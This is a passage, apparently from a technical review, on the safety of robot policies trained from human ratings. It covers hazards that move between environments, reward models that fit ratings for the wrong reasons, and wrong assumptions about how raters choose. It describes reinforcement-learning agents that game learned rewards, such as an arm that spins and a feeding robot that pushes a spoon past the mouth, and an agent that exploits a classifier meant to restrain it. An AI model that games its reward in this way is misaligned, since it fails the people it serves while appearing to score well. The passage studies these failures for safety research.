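Experiments without human ratings give some idea of what to expect. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that reaches past two pillars it cannot sense. With an ordinary reward, the arm learned to pass with almost no clearance, and it became much less safe when the pillars were thicker than in training. With an added reward term based on an artificial potential field, which acts like a repulsive force around each pillar, the arm learned to keep several centimetres away and stayed safe over the whole range of thicknesses tested.

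A margin of this kind protects against a hazard that grows or shifts by a few centimetres, but not against one that moves across the room. A rater who marks down only collisions would not reward the robot for keeping this margin, because a clip of an arm that misses a pillar by a millimetre contains no collision.

Sensors help only if they detect a hazard and the policy treats it as one. In *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026), a real humanoid robot walked between ten pairs of start and goal points in each of three settings. With its learned policy, it had no collisions among solid, convex obstacles like those in its training. It collided twice among ladders with cardboard tubes sticking out, and four times among thin tubes hung at head height, which the researchers chose because lidar barely detects them. With a control barrier function, a filter that corrects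 commands likely to bring the robot too close to an obstacle, it had no collisions in any setting. But each setting had only ten runs, and by the same calculation as for the thousand clean runs, ten clean runs are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%.

### How far forty labels reach

In the thought experiment, the safety of some states has changed since humans rated them. A more ordinary problem is that humans never rated most states, so the training program has to estimate their value from the few that were rated.

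Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, made this guess unusually explicit. Their raters label single clips of 20 steps as bad, neutral or good, and every state in a clip takes the clip's label. There is no reward model to train. Instead, the method uses the map $\phi$ from METRA, which places states close together if the robot can get from one to the other in few steps. To value a new state, the program finds the distances $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ on this map to the nearest bad, neutral and good labelled states, and computes

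$$w(s) = \frac{0 \cdot e^{-d_0} + 1 \cdot e^{-d_1} + 2 \cdot e^{-d_2}}{e^{-d_0} + e^{-d_1} + e^{-d_2}}.$$

The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 2 and multiplies METRA's reward for travelling. A state at distance 1 from a bad example and 3 from the other two kinds of example has a weight of 0.32, so the robot earns about a third of the usual reward for moving there. If the good example is at distance 1 instead, the weight is 1.68.

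The map matters because a robot standing up and a robot that has fallen over can have almost the same coordinates. When the researchers measured distance between raw states instead, the four-legged Ant robot's score in one test fell by half.

In that test, called Ant North, a wedge of floor to the north counts as safe and everything else counts as unsafe. The score, called safe coverage, is the number of safe floor squares the skills visit minus the number of unsafe ones. A programmed rater supplied the labels. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five training runs. In Ant Hole, a second test, four large holes surround the starting point.

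| Labelled clips | Ant North | Ant Hole |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,333 ± 129 | 1,149 ± 127 |
| 20 | 1,036 ± 592 | 830 ± 244 |
| 10 | 801 ± 654 | 766 ± 220 |

In Ant North, METRA, which uses no labels, scored −1,426, and a version of COLLIE with perfect hand-written guidance about the safe area scored 1,381. With only forty short rated clips, COLLIE did nearly as well as that version. With ten clips, its average was far better than METRA's, but the scores varied so much that a run one standard deviation below the mean would score only 147, so someone who trains a robot once with ten labels cannot count on getting the average score.

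Safe coverage is a lenient measure of safety because it subtracts one point for an unsafe square whether the skills cross it once or a thousand times, and a robot can offset that by exploring one more safe square. The share of visited squares that were safe is easier to interpret. It was 97% in Ant North and 91% in Ant Hole, where the robot evidently still went into the holes.

Luan and colleagues' program also prioritises showing raters clips whose states are far from those already labelled. In Ant Hole, this method scored 1,149, compared with 634 with random selection. At the listed settings, labelling starts after an initial period and continues through most of the 10,000 training rounds, with five clips labelled every 1,000 rounds. HaSD's ratings in the round room ended much earlier, so COLLIE's raters saw more of the behaviour learned later in training.

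When real people labelled drawings of the robot's path, skills in a third Ant test scored 361, compared with 362 when the programmed rater supplied the labels. The researchers also simulated raters who were unsure where the safety boundary lay by making labels random within a band around it. With the wider of two bands, the Ant North score fell from 1,333 to 1,084.

They support the method with an error bound. If $w$ is used to classify each state by its most likely label, the share of wrong classifications is eventually at most

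$$2P^* - \tfrac{3}{2}(P^*)^2,$$

where $P^*$ is the error rate of the best possible classifier. This is above zero when raters give different labels to the same state. If the best possible classifier is wrong 5% of the time, the bound is 9.6%.

The proof only shows what happens eventually, as the number of states with each label grows without limit. It also assumes that the labelled states are independent draws from one distribution and that the chance of each label varies continuously from state to state. Forty clips contain 800 states. Each clip's 20 states are consecutive moments of the same run, and the program picked the clips for their novelty, so the states aren't independent draws. The chance of a bad label also jumps at the edge of a hole. That edge would hardly matter with endless labels, but with 800 labelled states, mistakes are most likely there.

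More importantly for use in a new environment, the bound assumes that each state's label stays the same. If someone moves a hole, the nearest labelled neighbours still have their old labels. The weight $w$ also depends only on the differences between the three distances, so a state at distances 101, 103 and 103 gets the same weight of 0.32 as one at distances 1, 3 and 3, although the first is far from anything a rater has seen. The program could detect this from the distances it has already computed.

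### Levels that the agent never trained on

Training in many layouts may not be enough to keep an agent safe in new ones. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on a limited number of small grid worlds with walls, a goal and deadly lava. They then tested it, with no further learning, on new levels from the same generator. Even after playing nearly optimally on 1,000 training levels, a standard agent did not reliably avoid the lava on unseen ones.

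Both sets of levels came from the same generator, so there was no shift in the usual sense, and $W$ in the bound was 1. The failure came from measuring $\varepsilon$ on levels the agent had practised, where it may have learned the right moves for each level without learning to avoid lava. To estimate the violation rate for new layouts, raters have to watch the skills in layouts not used in training, even if every future layout will be of the same general type.

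Two simple changes each reduced the number of deaths on unseen levels, though not to zero, even after training on only a few levels. Neither reduced the share of levels solved. One was an ensemble of nine networks, each of which estimated the value of every action. A single network might overrate a step into the lava, but averaging the estimates makes such an error less likely to decide the move. The other was a blocker, a separate classifier trained to recognise catastrophic actions. It blocked an action when it put the probability of catastrophe above 50%.

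The ensemble was much less useful in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps. OATML (2019), the Oxford research group behind the study, reports that averaging five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes in the game. A jump can end in lava about five time steps after it begins, and the agent cannot change course in mid-air. The researchers suspected that averaging made matters worse by mixing different agents' plans, so that one step no longer followed from the last. If so, the same problem could affect legged robots, which also start to fall several time steps before they hit the ground.

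Disagreement among the five agents still improved predictions of whether a catastrophe would happen on the next step when the agents had trained on only ten levels, so a system could use it as a signal to call for a person. It helped less with predictions ten steps ahead or after training on 200 levels. A warning one step ahead would come too late for a jump already under way.

Recent work tests agents on harder changes of layout. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an unseen layout is an easy test if it lies between layouts the agent has practised. For example, an agent trained with goals on the black squares of a chessboard can probably find its way to the white ones. They therefore placed obstacles and goals mostly near the centre of the map in training and mostly near the edges in testing. The chance of an obstacle at distance $d$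 from the centre was proportional to $e^{-\alpha d}$ in training and to $e^{\alpha d}$ in testing.

The researchers proved that the overlap between the two distributions vanishes as $\alpha$ grows, but the bound becomes useless well before then. With $\alpha = 1$ and a single obstacle on a nine-by-nine grid, an obstacle in a given corner is roughly a hundred times as likely in testing as in training. That would turn a violation rate of 0.3% in training into an upper limit of about 30% in testing. Their grid had 25 obstacles, and the ratios for individual obstacles multiply.

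Like the robot in the round room, the agent in this grid senses only its own position. It still coped with the new layouts because its network also receives a record of everything that has happened in the current layout so far, including a cost signal each time it stepped on an obstacle. Over successive episodes, its costs fell and its rewards rose. In a continuous version of the task, a rival method that imitates the learning histories of other agents also earned more reward over time, but its costs did not fall.

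This method can handle a hazard that has moved, but it depends on things that a rated skill usually lacks. A programmed signal told the agent about every violation in the new room, and the agent had to commit some violations to learn where the obstacles were. The researchers' limits in the grid allowed between 1 and 10 obstacle steps per episode, which may be acceptable when the harm is scuffed furniture but would not be when the hazard is a staircase.

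*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on each action. A learned model predicts the action's future safety cost, and if the prediction exceeds what remains of the episode's safety budget, the action becomes less likely. An action predicted to exceed the budget by 3 units keeps only about 5% of its weight. The check lowered or matched the average cost on all five benchmarks and raised the reward on four. The paper also proves a limit on how fast the safety margin can shrink from one step to the next, but errors in the learned models loosen that limit. Because those models also come from training, an unfamiliar layout can increase their errors, which the proof does not bound.

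The gap between training and use also appears when the environment responds differently to the same actions. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) reports that policies trained on simulated diabetes patients met their safety limits in training but frequently broke them with new patients, whose bodies responded differently. Earlier, in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) trained agents in varied simulations to estimate risk and move cautiously under unknown dynamics. This led to fewer failures in tests that included car driving and half-cheetah locomotion.

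### Which changes the rated skills have faced

Those layout experiments show that agents trained with an explicit measure of safety can become unsafe in new conditions, and that suitable sensors, margins or on-the-spot feedback can help. None of them used human ratings or a simulated rater. It is reasonable to expect similar trouble with a reward model built from a few dozen clips, which has less information about safety than a programmed measure of safety, but this is an inference from other kinds of training.

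The experiments with rated skills changed much less. HaSD's navigation test gave the robot new goals and starting points. COLLIE's tests added a reward for moving fast or reaching goals, with penalties for the same unsafe areas or behaviours as in training. Luan and colleagues also distorted the Ant's observations by about 10%, which lowered safe coverage from 362 to 321. They do not say whether the distortion began only after training.

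The test with a simulated car comes closest to a change of layout. Each experiment put the hazards in new random places, where they stayed fixed, and trained new skills with new labels. The test therefore covered the training method in several layouts, but no skill was tested in a layout other than the one it was trained in. Even for the version with perfect guidance, only 37% of the squares the car visited were safe.

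Neither Hussonnois and colleagues nor Luan and colleagues report moving a hazard or changing the physics after the ratings had shaped the skills. In the table below, a dash means the researchers report no such test. The table omits SRSD, which learns from labelled types of behaviour, because its tests did not measure safety. It also has no column for the shift caused by learning, which occurs in all of these experiments as the policy changes between rating sessions.

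| Experiment | Starting state | Hazard layout | Observation | Dynamics | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaSD, round room | Random, after retraining | – | – | – | Random goals |
| HaSD, Hazard-Room | – | – | – | – | – |
| COLLIE, Ant | – | – | Noise of about 10% | – | Fast movement, same unsafe areas |
| COLLIE, half-cheetah | – | – | – | – | Random goals, same penalty for flipping |
| COLLIE, simulated car | – | New only with new training and labels | – | – | – |

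## Reward models that fit the ratings for the wrong reasons

A reward model can predict a rater's choices almost perfectly and still give high scores to behaviour the rater would reject. Comparisons record which clip a person preferred but not why, and several explanations may fit those choices equally well within one training environment. If the reward model has learned the wrong explanation, the error can show up in a new environment. It can also show up after more training in the original one, because an agent that maximises a learned reward drifts towards behaviour the reward model scores too highly.

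### Dark floor and hazardous floor

Return to the training room where every hazardous patch has a dark floor, and suppose that all the safe floor is pale. A very simple reward model has two inputs at each step. The input $h$ is 1 if the robot is in a hazard, and $d$ is 1 if the floor is dark. The model's score for the step is

$$\hat r = -a\,h - b\,d,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are weights that it learns from comparisons. The rater cares only about hazards and subtracts 1 for each step in one, so the right weights are $a = 1$ and $b = 0$.

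In this room $h$ and $d$ are always equal, so three steps across a hazard lower the score by $3(a+b)$. The ratings can fix the sum $a+b$ at 1, but not the individual values of $a$ and $b$. Whatever the split, the model gives a probability of 0.95 that the rater prefers a clean route to one with three hazardous steps. Researchers usually check a reward model on ratings held out from training, but these come from the same room, so they can't distinguish between the possible splits either.

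Now the robot moves to a building where a hazard has a pale floor and some safe floor is dark. One route crosses three steps of the pale hazard, and another of the same length crosses three steps of safe dark floor.

| Weights | Score of the hazardous route | Score of the safe route | Predicted probability that the rater prefers the safe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1,\ b=0$ | −3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| $a=0.5,\ b=0.5$ | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.50 |
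| $a=0,\ b=1$ | 0 | −3 | 0.05 |

If both weights start at zero, ordinary training ends up in the middle row, because the two inputs are identical in every clip, so each update changes both weights equally. The robot would then take whichever route scored better on something else, such as the diversity reward.

Adding a few informative clips may not help much, and the accuracy figure may hide the problem. If 2% of the comparisons involve a pale hazard, a model that relies only on colour could get all of those wrong and still predict 98% of the ratings. The errors look like ordinary noise, but they concern the situation the robot will meet in the new building.

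### Why training finds the errors

Accuracy on held-out ratings measures how well a reward model does on average over behaviour already recorded. Training selects the behaviour that the reward model scores highest, so errors in the highest scores matter most.

Suppose that 1,000 routes are all equally good, and that the reward model's score for each has a normally distributed random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The score of a route picked at random is right on average. But the highest score is about 3.2 too high on average, because it belongs to the route with the largest positive error. Reinforcement learning searches far more than 1,000 behaviours, and it can reach situations where no ratings constrain the scores.

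*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tests how much damage such reward models do. It counts a reward as misidentified when the reward model has low error on held-out ratings but the policy trained on it does badly on the true reward.

Their three main tasks were simulated. In Reacher, an arm with two joints must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers recorded 324 runs of each task, ranging from expert performance to random movement. A simulated rater then used the true reward to compare every possible pair of runs, 52,326 for each task. Held-out ratings came from 60 other runs.

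They trained one agent on the resulting reward model and another on the true reward, for a million steps each. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Task and held-out accuracy | Agent trained on | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 96.6% | Reward model | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding, 97.6% | Reward model | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
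| | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching, 92.8% | Reward model | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model gave the higher score to the agent that was worse at the task. Poor training therefore can't explain the agents' failures. They earned plenty of learned reward, but that reward didn't match how well they did the task.

In Feeding, the reward model went wrong because nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front. Let $x$ be the spoon's position in centimetres, with 0 at the mouth and negative numbers in front of it. The right score for distance is $-|x|$, which is highest at the mouth. But $-|x|$ equals $x$ whenever the spoon is in front of the mouth, and the reward model learned something close to $x$. Ten centimetres past the mouth, the right score is −10 but the learned score is about +10, so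 the robot pushed the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the recordings, faster joint movement was associated with slightly higher rewards, so the reward model put a small positive weight on speed. This weight has little effect at low speeds but a large one at high speeds. For example, if the model adds 0.01 per unit of speed (an invented figure), a speed of 5 adds 0.05 to the reward at every step, while a speed of 500 adds 5. The same model had correctly given a lower score to a recorded run in which the arm only folded than to one in which it reached the target.

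Adding comparisons helped more in some tasks than in others. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326, the success rate rose from 6% to 44% to 60% in Feeding but only from 4% to 5% to 10% in Reacher, and it never exceeded 1.3% in Itch Scratching. These comparisons came from only 40, 120 and 324 runs, which means much of the extra data was new pairings of the same runs.

The simulated half-cheetah was an exception. With the two larger sets of comparisons, the reward model scored an expert about as high as the agent trained on it, or higher, so the agent's remaining shortfall seems to come from how the agent was trained. Tien and colleagues attribute this exception to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, a quantity the reward model received directly. Avoiding hazards in an unfamiliar building is probably more like the itch-scratching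 task than like running forwards, because the right score depends on several inputs together.

In these experiments, the agents reached unfamiliar states through learning alone, in the same environment where the ratings were collected. A new environment, such as one with different walls or physics, adds its own unfamiliar states and breaks more of the coincidences that the reward model may depend on.

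### Extra inputs, missing inputs and noisy raters

The researchers call an input a distractor if it has no effect on the true reward. In Reacher, eight of the thirteen inputs were distractors, including the angles and speeds of the joints. Performance improved almost linearly as the researchers removed them. In Feeding, removing distractors didn't help, because the model had misused the distance from spoon to mouth, which does affect the true reward.

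For its skills to work on several floor plans, a robot needs sensors to detect when a hazard has moved, but each additional sensor reading might also correlate with the ratings by chance.

Leaving out an input can be worse than adding a useless one. When Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food from the reward model in the Feeding task, the success rate was 4%, compared with 97% when the model had everything the ratings depended on. The robot carried the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent with the same restricted view but the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the agent could do the task without sensing the food, but the reward model couldn't learn to score it without that information. In Lang and colleagues' work on hidden hazards, the rater lacks information, whereas here the reward model lacked information that the rater had.

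Slightly noisy ratings also did a lot of damage. One simulated rater chose between clips with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry rule, instead of always picking the clip with the higher total reward. Fewer than 3% of its labels were wrong, and the reward model's held-out accuracy was at least as good as with a perfect rater, but the agents did far worse. The noise followed exactly the rule that the reward model assumed, so even a correct preference model does not protect against misidentification. With noisy ratings, adding more comparisons seemed to make the agents even worse.

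Held-out accuracy was generally a poor guide to how agents would behave. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. To find out why, Tien and colleagues compared a small and a larger reward model with the true reward using EPIC distance, which measures how far apart two reward functions are while ignoring certain differences that cannot change the best policy. The larger model was closer to the true reward on the states in the ratings (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that the agents reached during training (0.707 against 0.598).

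Tien and colleagues tried two obvious repairs, and both failed. First, they trained a classifier to tell rated behaviour from new behaviour and penalised the agent for straying from what had been rated. The agent found ways to exploit the classifier too, and its performance fell further. In a second test, which they describe as preliminary, they collected new comparisons during training, over 50 rounds with ten new runs in each. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the agent still behaved poorly. Christiano and colleagues had found that continued ratings worked much better than ratings collected once at the start. The two results are compatible, because new ratings can correct the errors they happen to cover, but 50 rounds may not cover enough of them.

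Performance in Itch Scratching did rise sharply when the reward model received a hand-made input indicating whether the robot had just made a proper scratching motion. The model already had all the measurements it needed to work this out, but it had not learned to combine them. The equivalent for navigation would be a reliable signal that the robot is in a hazard, which is close to what human ratings are supposed to replace.

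### How low the error would have to be

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) studied mathematically whether a more accurate reward model is enough to prevent this problem. They measured the model's error as an average over a data distribution $D$, which gives the probability of each state-action pair in the data. They measured harm by regret, the true return an agent loses by following its policy instead of the best one.

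They prove that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, provided $D$ gives every combination some probability. They also prove that for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow a reward model to achieve that error and still lead to a policy with high regret.

A reward model can have a low average error and still give a bad policy the highest possible score. Let $\varepsilon$ be the permitted average error, as a share of the full range of the true reward. Suppose all the combinations of state and action that a bad policy ever visits have a total probability below $\varepsilon$ under $D$. A reward model could give each of those combinations the highest possible reward and match the true reward everywhere else. Its error would be at most the full range on those combinations and zero elsewhere, so the average would be below $\varepsilon$. But the bad policy would earn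 the highest possible reward at every step, so no other policy could score higher.

A grid version of the round room with 1,000 squares and eight directions of movement would have 8,000 combinations of square and direction. A fixed route of 75 steps uses at most 75 of them, or 0.94%. If the data were spread evenly over the combinations, a reward model could be exactly right on more than 99% of the data and still rank the most hazardous route in the room highest.

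The guarantee runs the other way. If every combination has a probability of at least $m$, then an average error of $\varepsilon$ means that no single reward is off by more than $\varepsilon/m$. Over $T$ steps, the total for any route is off by at most $T\varepsilon/m$. In the worst case, the reward model underrates the best route by that much and overrates the chosen one by the same amount, so

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2T\varepsilon}{m}.$$

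In the grid room, $T = 75$ and $m = 1/8{,}000$, so the bound is $1{,}200{,}000\,\varepsilon$. Guaranteeing a loss no larger than the difference between the best and worst possible single step requires an average error below about one in 1.2 million. For a robot that sees camera images, there are so many combinations that no practical error rate would be low enough for this kind of guarantee. In a new building, some combinations have zero probability under the old data, so $m$ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

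This worst-case result shows that a harmful reward model can exist at a given error, but not how often training produces one. The spinning arm and the misdirected spoon are evidence that training sometimes does so without anyone arranging it. Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems remain when the agent is penalized for departing from a reference policy, which is consistent with the failure of the penalty Tien and colleagues tried.

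### Training a fresh agent on a finished reward model

One way to reuse human ratings in a new building is to keep the reward model and train a new policy there. This assumes the reward model captures what the raters wanted, independently of the agent that was trained alongside it.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in the easiest case, where the environment stays the same. They trained an agent and a reward model together in the usual way, using simulated comparisons. Then they froze the reward model and used its scores to train a new agent from random settings.

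In the half-cheetah experiments, the original agents trained for between one million and eight million steps in total. The number of comparisons stayed at 2,000, so longer runs had more training between rating sessions. With more training, the original agents ran better, but fresh agents trained on the resulting reward models ran worse. Judging the reward models by the original agents' performance would therefore have favored the ones that worked less well for fresh agents.

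The researchers suspect the clips are the cause. An agent that trains for a long time between sessions soon runs well, so most of its clips show good running, and few show the stages between stumbling and running. A fresh agent begins by stumbling, and the reward model was trained on few clips of that behavior. The explanation is plausible but untested, and the same change did not cause this harm in a small grid world.

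The problem also appears in another of their grid worlds, which has an inner and an outer room joined by a narrow doorway. The true reward favours staying in the inner room. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room. When the reward model was a single neural network, it gave some squares in the outer room very high scores for no reason. Many of the fresh agents went there and earned almost none of the true reward. Others did better than the original agents, so the outcome depended largely on luck.

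Averaging five reward models removed the failures in this grid world. As with the ensemble in Kenton and colleagues' lava levels, the networks rarely make the same error, so averaging reduces rewards that are wrongly high. The ensemble barely affected the original agents, so a conventional evaluation would have missed the benefit. McKinney and colleagues warn that both remedies, ensembles and less training between sessions, may not work on larger problems. Ensembles also help only where the networks disagree. In the room with dark hazards, five networks trained on the same ratings could all learn to rely on colour.

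A later result is more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that uses feedback to correct a flawed reward function. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, new policies trained on the corrected rewards were close to the best possible. In glucose monitoring, though, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than the researchers had used during the repair. They advise training a new policy for the same number of steps. A skill-learning method that stops collecting ratings early, as HaSD does in the round room, goes against that advice.

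A reward model that fits its training data for the wrong reasons can still produce good behaviour in a new environment, but that is weak evidence that it will do so in another. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward models on an expert's moves in simple grid worlds and examined which parts of the image affected the scores. When they moved one reward model to a world with a second goal, its outputs changed a great deal. Policies trained on it still earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward, since many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour in a given world. But in a world with an object that destroyed the goal, the same learned reward would have sent the agent towards that object.

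### Better comparisons and stated reasons

When several explanations fit the ratings, one remedy is to choose comparisons that distinguish between them. This is harder when all clips come from a fixed set of recordings, the case that Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) studied in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. They built six small grid-world tasks with deliberate false clues.

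In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, still water reliably indicates success, so a reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere. In the other three, the false clue is a position or a colour. For example, the goal is nearly always in the same place during training, next to a row of deadly lava cells, but can be elsewhere in testing.

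The IMPEC method keeps a ranked list of runs. At each stage it picks the run whose place in the ranking would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, and asks the rater where it belongs. Ranking yields more information per answer, because sorting 100 runs takes at most 573 questions if the rater is consistent, and the sorted list implies the results of all 4,950 possible pairwise comparisons.

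In the lava task with the glass of water, agents trained on IMPEC's reward model had an average return of 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Agents trained with standard preference learning averaged 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8, because some runs learned the real goal and others learned the false clue. In the version with a moving goal, the averages were 7.2 for IMPEC and 3.5 for standard preference learning. No method succeeded at the task of going to a particular door. The evidence for an improvement is generally weak, since each method had five training runs and the better results had $p$-values of up to 0.1. Chen and colleagues also kept the ratings fairly free of noise, which matters because one wrong answer can put a run in the wrong part of the list.

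A full ranking can't solve the problem alone, since Tien and colleagues' data already contained every possible pair among their 324 runs. The choice of runs must matter too. If no recording shows still water away from the goal, changing the order of the questions won't reveal the mistake.

Raters could also explain their ratings. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to fetch a box big enough for toys. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a reward model can fit the ratings by favouring red. The paper's method, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to each rating, such as "because it picks up the large box".

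A language model that stays fixed turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and a trainable network turns the clip into a vector $\phi$. The method splits the clip's vector into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

Training requires the part along the reason to account for the rater's choice. The stricter of two versions also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both clips' scores, so that other differences between the clips cannot explain the preference. Hwang and colleagues tested the method by swapping the objects' colours after training. They report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods under such shifts, and policies that perform up to twice as well on new tasks.

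The reason names the relevant feature but doesn't identify it in the image. If red and large coincided in every clip of every task, the network could place redness along the direction for "large" and still satisfy the training rule perfectly. Reasons should help most when raters give the same one across comparisons where the colours differ. For the robot in the dark-floored room, "it avoids the hazard" would help much more if at least a few of the raters' clips showed a hazard on a pale floor.

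### Rating situations that have not happened

Those clips need not come from real runs. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, had a program invent situations for raters to judge. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of how the world works, or takes one as given, and then searches for imagined behaviour of four kinds:

- behaviour on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most
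- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which may expose scores that are too high
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which supplies examples of danger
- behaviour unlike anything rated so far

Each search maximises $J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$, where $J$ measures one of the four qualities, $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the imagined run $\tau$ under the world model, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the run has to be. The rater labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. In the navigation test, a state's score was the average of 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe, weighted by the reward model's probabilities. A state to which the reward model assigns a 90% probability of being good and a 10% probability of being unsafe scores $0.9 - 1.0 = -0.1$, slightly worse than neutral.

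The navigation test changed the starting state. A moving point had to reach a goal in the lower left of a square while avoiding a trap in the upper right. In training it started in the lower left corner, and in testing it started in the upper right, with the trap between it and the goal. No training run could start there, so ratings of those runs give no bound on the violation rate for the new starts.

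When a simulated rater labelled only ordinary runs, the reward model learned nothing about the trap. The agent never completed the task from the new start, and it ended up in the trap about 75% of the time. When the rater labelled imagined situations, the reward model classified all the unsafe states correctly, and the agent never entered the trap.

The method also caught an error like the one with the spoon. In the first recordings, a point moved up and to the right until it reached the goal, and an early reward model gave high scores to places beyond the goal in the same direction. Because the program searched for the highest predicted reward, it soon showed those places to the rater, who labelled them neutral.

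The comparison favored ReQueST, as Reddy and colleagues acknowledge when they call part of the set-up a sanity check. They set $\lambda$ to zero for this task, so the program could place the point anywhere in the square, including in the trap. They also gave the program the rules of movement instead of having it learn them. When testing began from the same corner as training, imagined situations were no better than ordinary clips and sometimes worse. The gain came from covering places that training missed, which left fewer questions for familiar places.

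The trap did not move. The reward model received only positions, so if someone had moved the trap afterwards, it would have failed in the same way as a map of the round room. A program can also simulate only what its world model can produce. In another test, the reward model had to handle handwritten digits from 0 to 4 when its training environment contained only 5 to 9, but the image generator had learned from all ten digits. A generator trained only on dark hazards might never produce a pale one.

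Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the method with camera images and real people. An agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena. In one version it could fall off the edge, and in another it had to avoid touching two blocks. Twenty contractors, told to stay safe, explored the arenas for a total of 160 hours, and the team used their recordings to train a model that predicts future video frames. Contractors then spent another ten hours watching clips generated by this model and drawing a curve for each one that rated every moment from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the next 200 showed behavior that the current reward model scored highest or lowest.

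In the arena with edges, the agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that learned by ordinary trial and error from the true reward ate all three, but fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and those that remained were all mistakes the contractors made while exploring. Leaving the unsafe recordings out of the training data made no significant difference to the finished agent's safety, so the reward model could learn to keep the agent away from the edge without any example of a fall.

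The form of the ratings mattered a lot. When contractors gave simple labels instead of curves, the agent could barely eat one apple consistently, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten. With curves, performance stopped improving after roughly 250 clips.

Rahtz and colleagues varied the colours of the walls and floor from run to run, which directly guards against a reward model that relies on floor colour. They also varied the starting point and the positions of the apples. But they trained a separate video model for each version and size of arena, and tested the agent in that same version and size. The experiment is therefore evidence about learning safely from people's ratings, and does not test what happens when the kind of hazard changes.

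The video model was also too inaccurate for people to check the finished agent by watching it in imagined runs. If the blocks were out of view at the start, the model made them appear in arbitrary places, so a rater labeling the clip would be rating a hazard that wasn't there. The researchers had to restrict the starting points so that the blocks were visible.

The method also depends on situations looking dangerous before any harm occurs. A rater can mark down an agent for being near a cliff edge before it falls. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous. They suggest training the video model on less serious accidents, such as dropped plastic cups, in the hope that it will generalise to porcelain.

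## Wrong assumptions about how people choose

A rater who marks down a robot for driving towards a cliff edge is sensibly judging what will happen after the clip ends. The usual training program treats each choice as a comparison of the rewards collected during two clips. This misrepresents the rater's judgment, because nothing bad happened during the clip itself.

This is called preference model misspecification. The labels are sincere, but the assumed link between what raters value and what they choose is false. More ratings don't fix the problem, because the program applies the same wrong formula to every new label. Simulations can also hide it. In the round room, the simulated rater used by Hussonnois and colleagues adds up a score over each clip, just as the training program assumes, so the assumption is true by construction.

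### Two rules for comparing clips

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two rules that raters might follow. The usual one concerns partial return, the total reward within a clip:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}, \qquad R=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, rearranged. Their alternative concerns regret, which measures how far the clip departs from the best available behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward that an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and then acts as well as possible. The difference $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is the optimal advantage. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The regret rule is

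$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}_2-\text{regret}_1)}}, \qquad \text{regret}=-\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

With deterministic dynamics, the sum simplifies to

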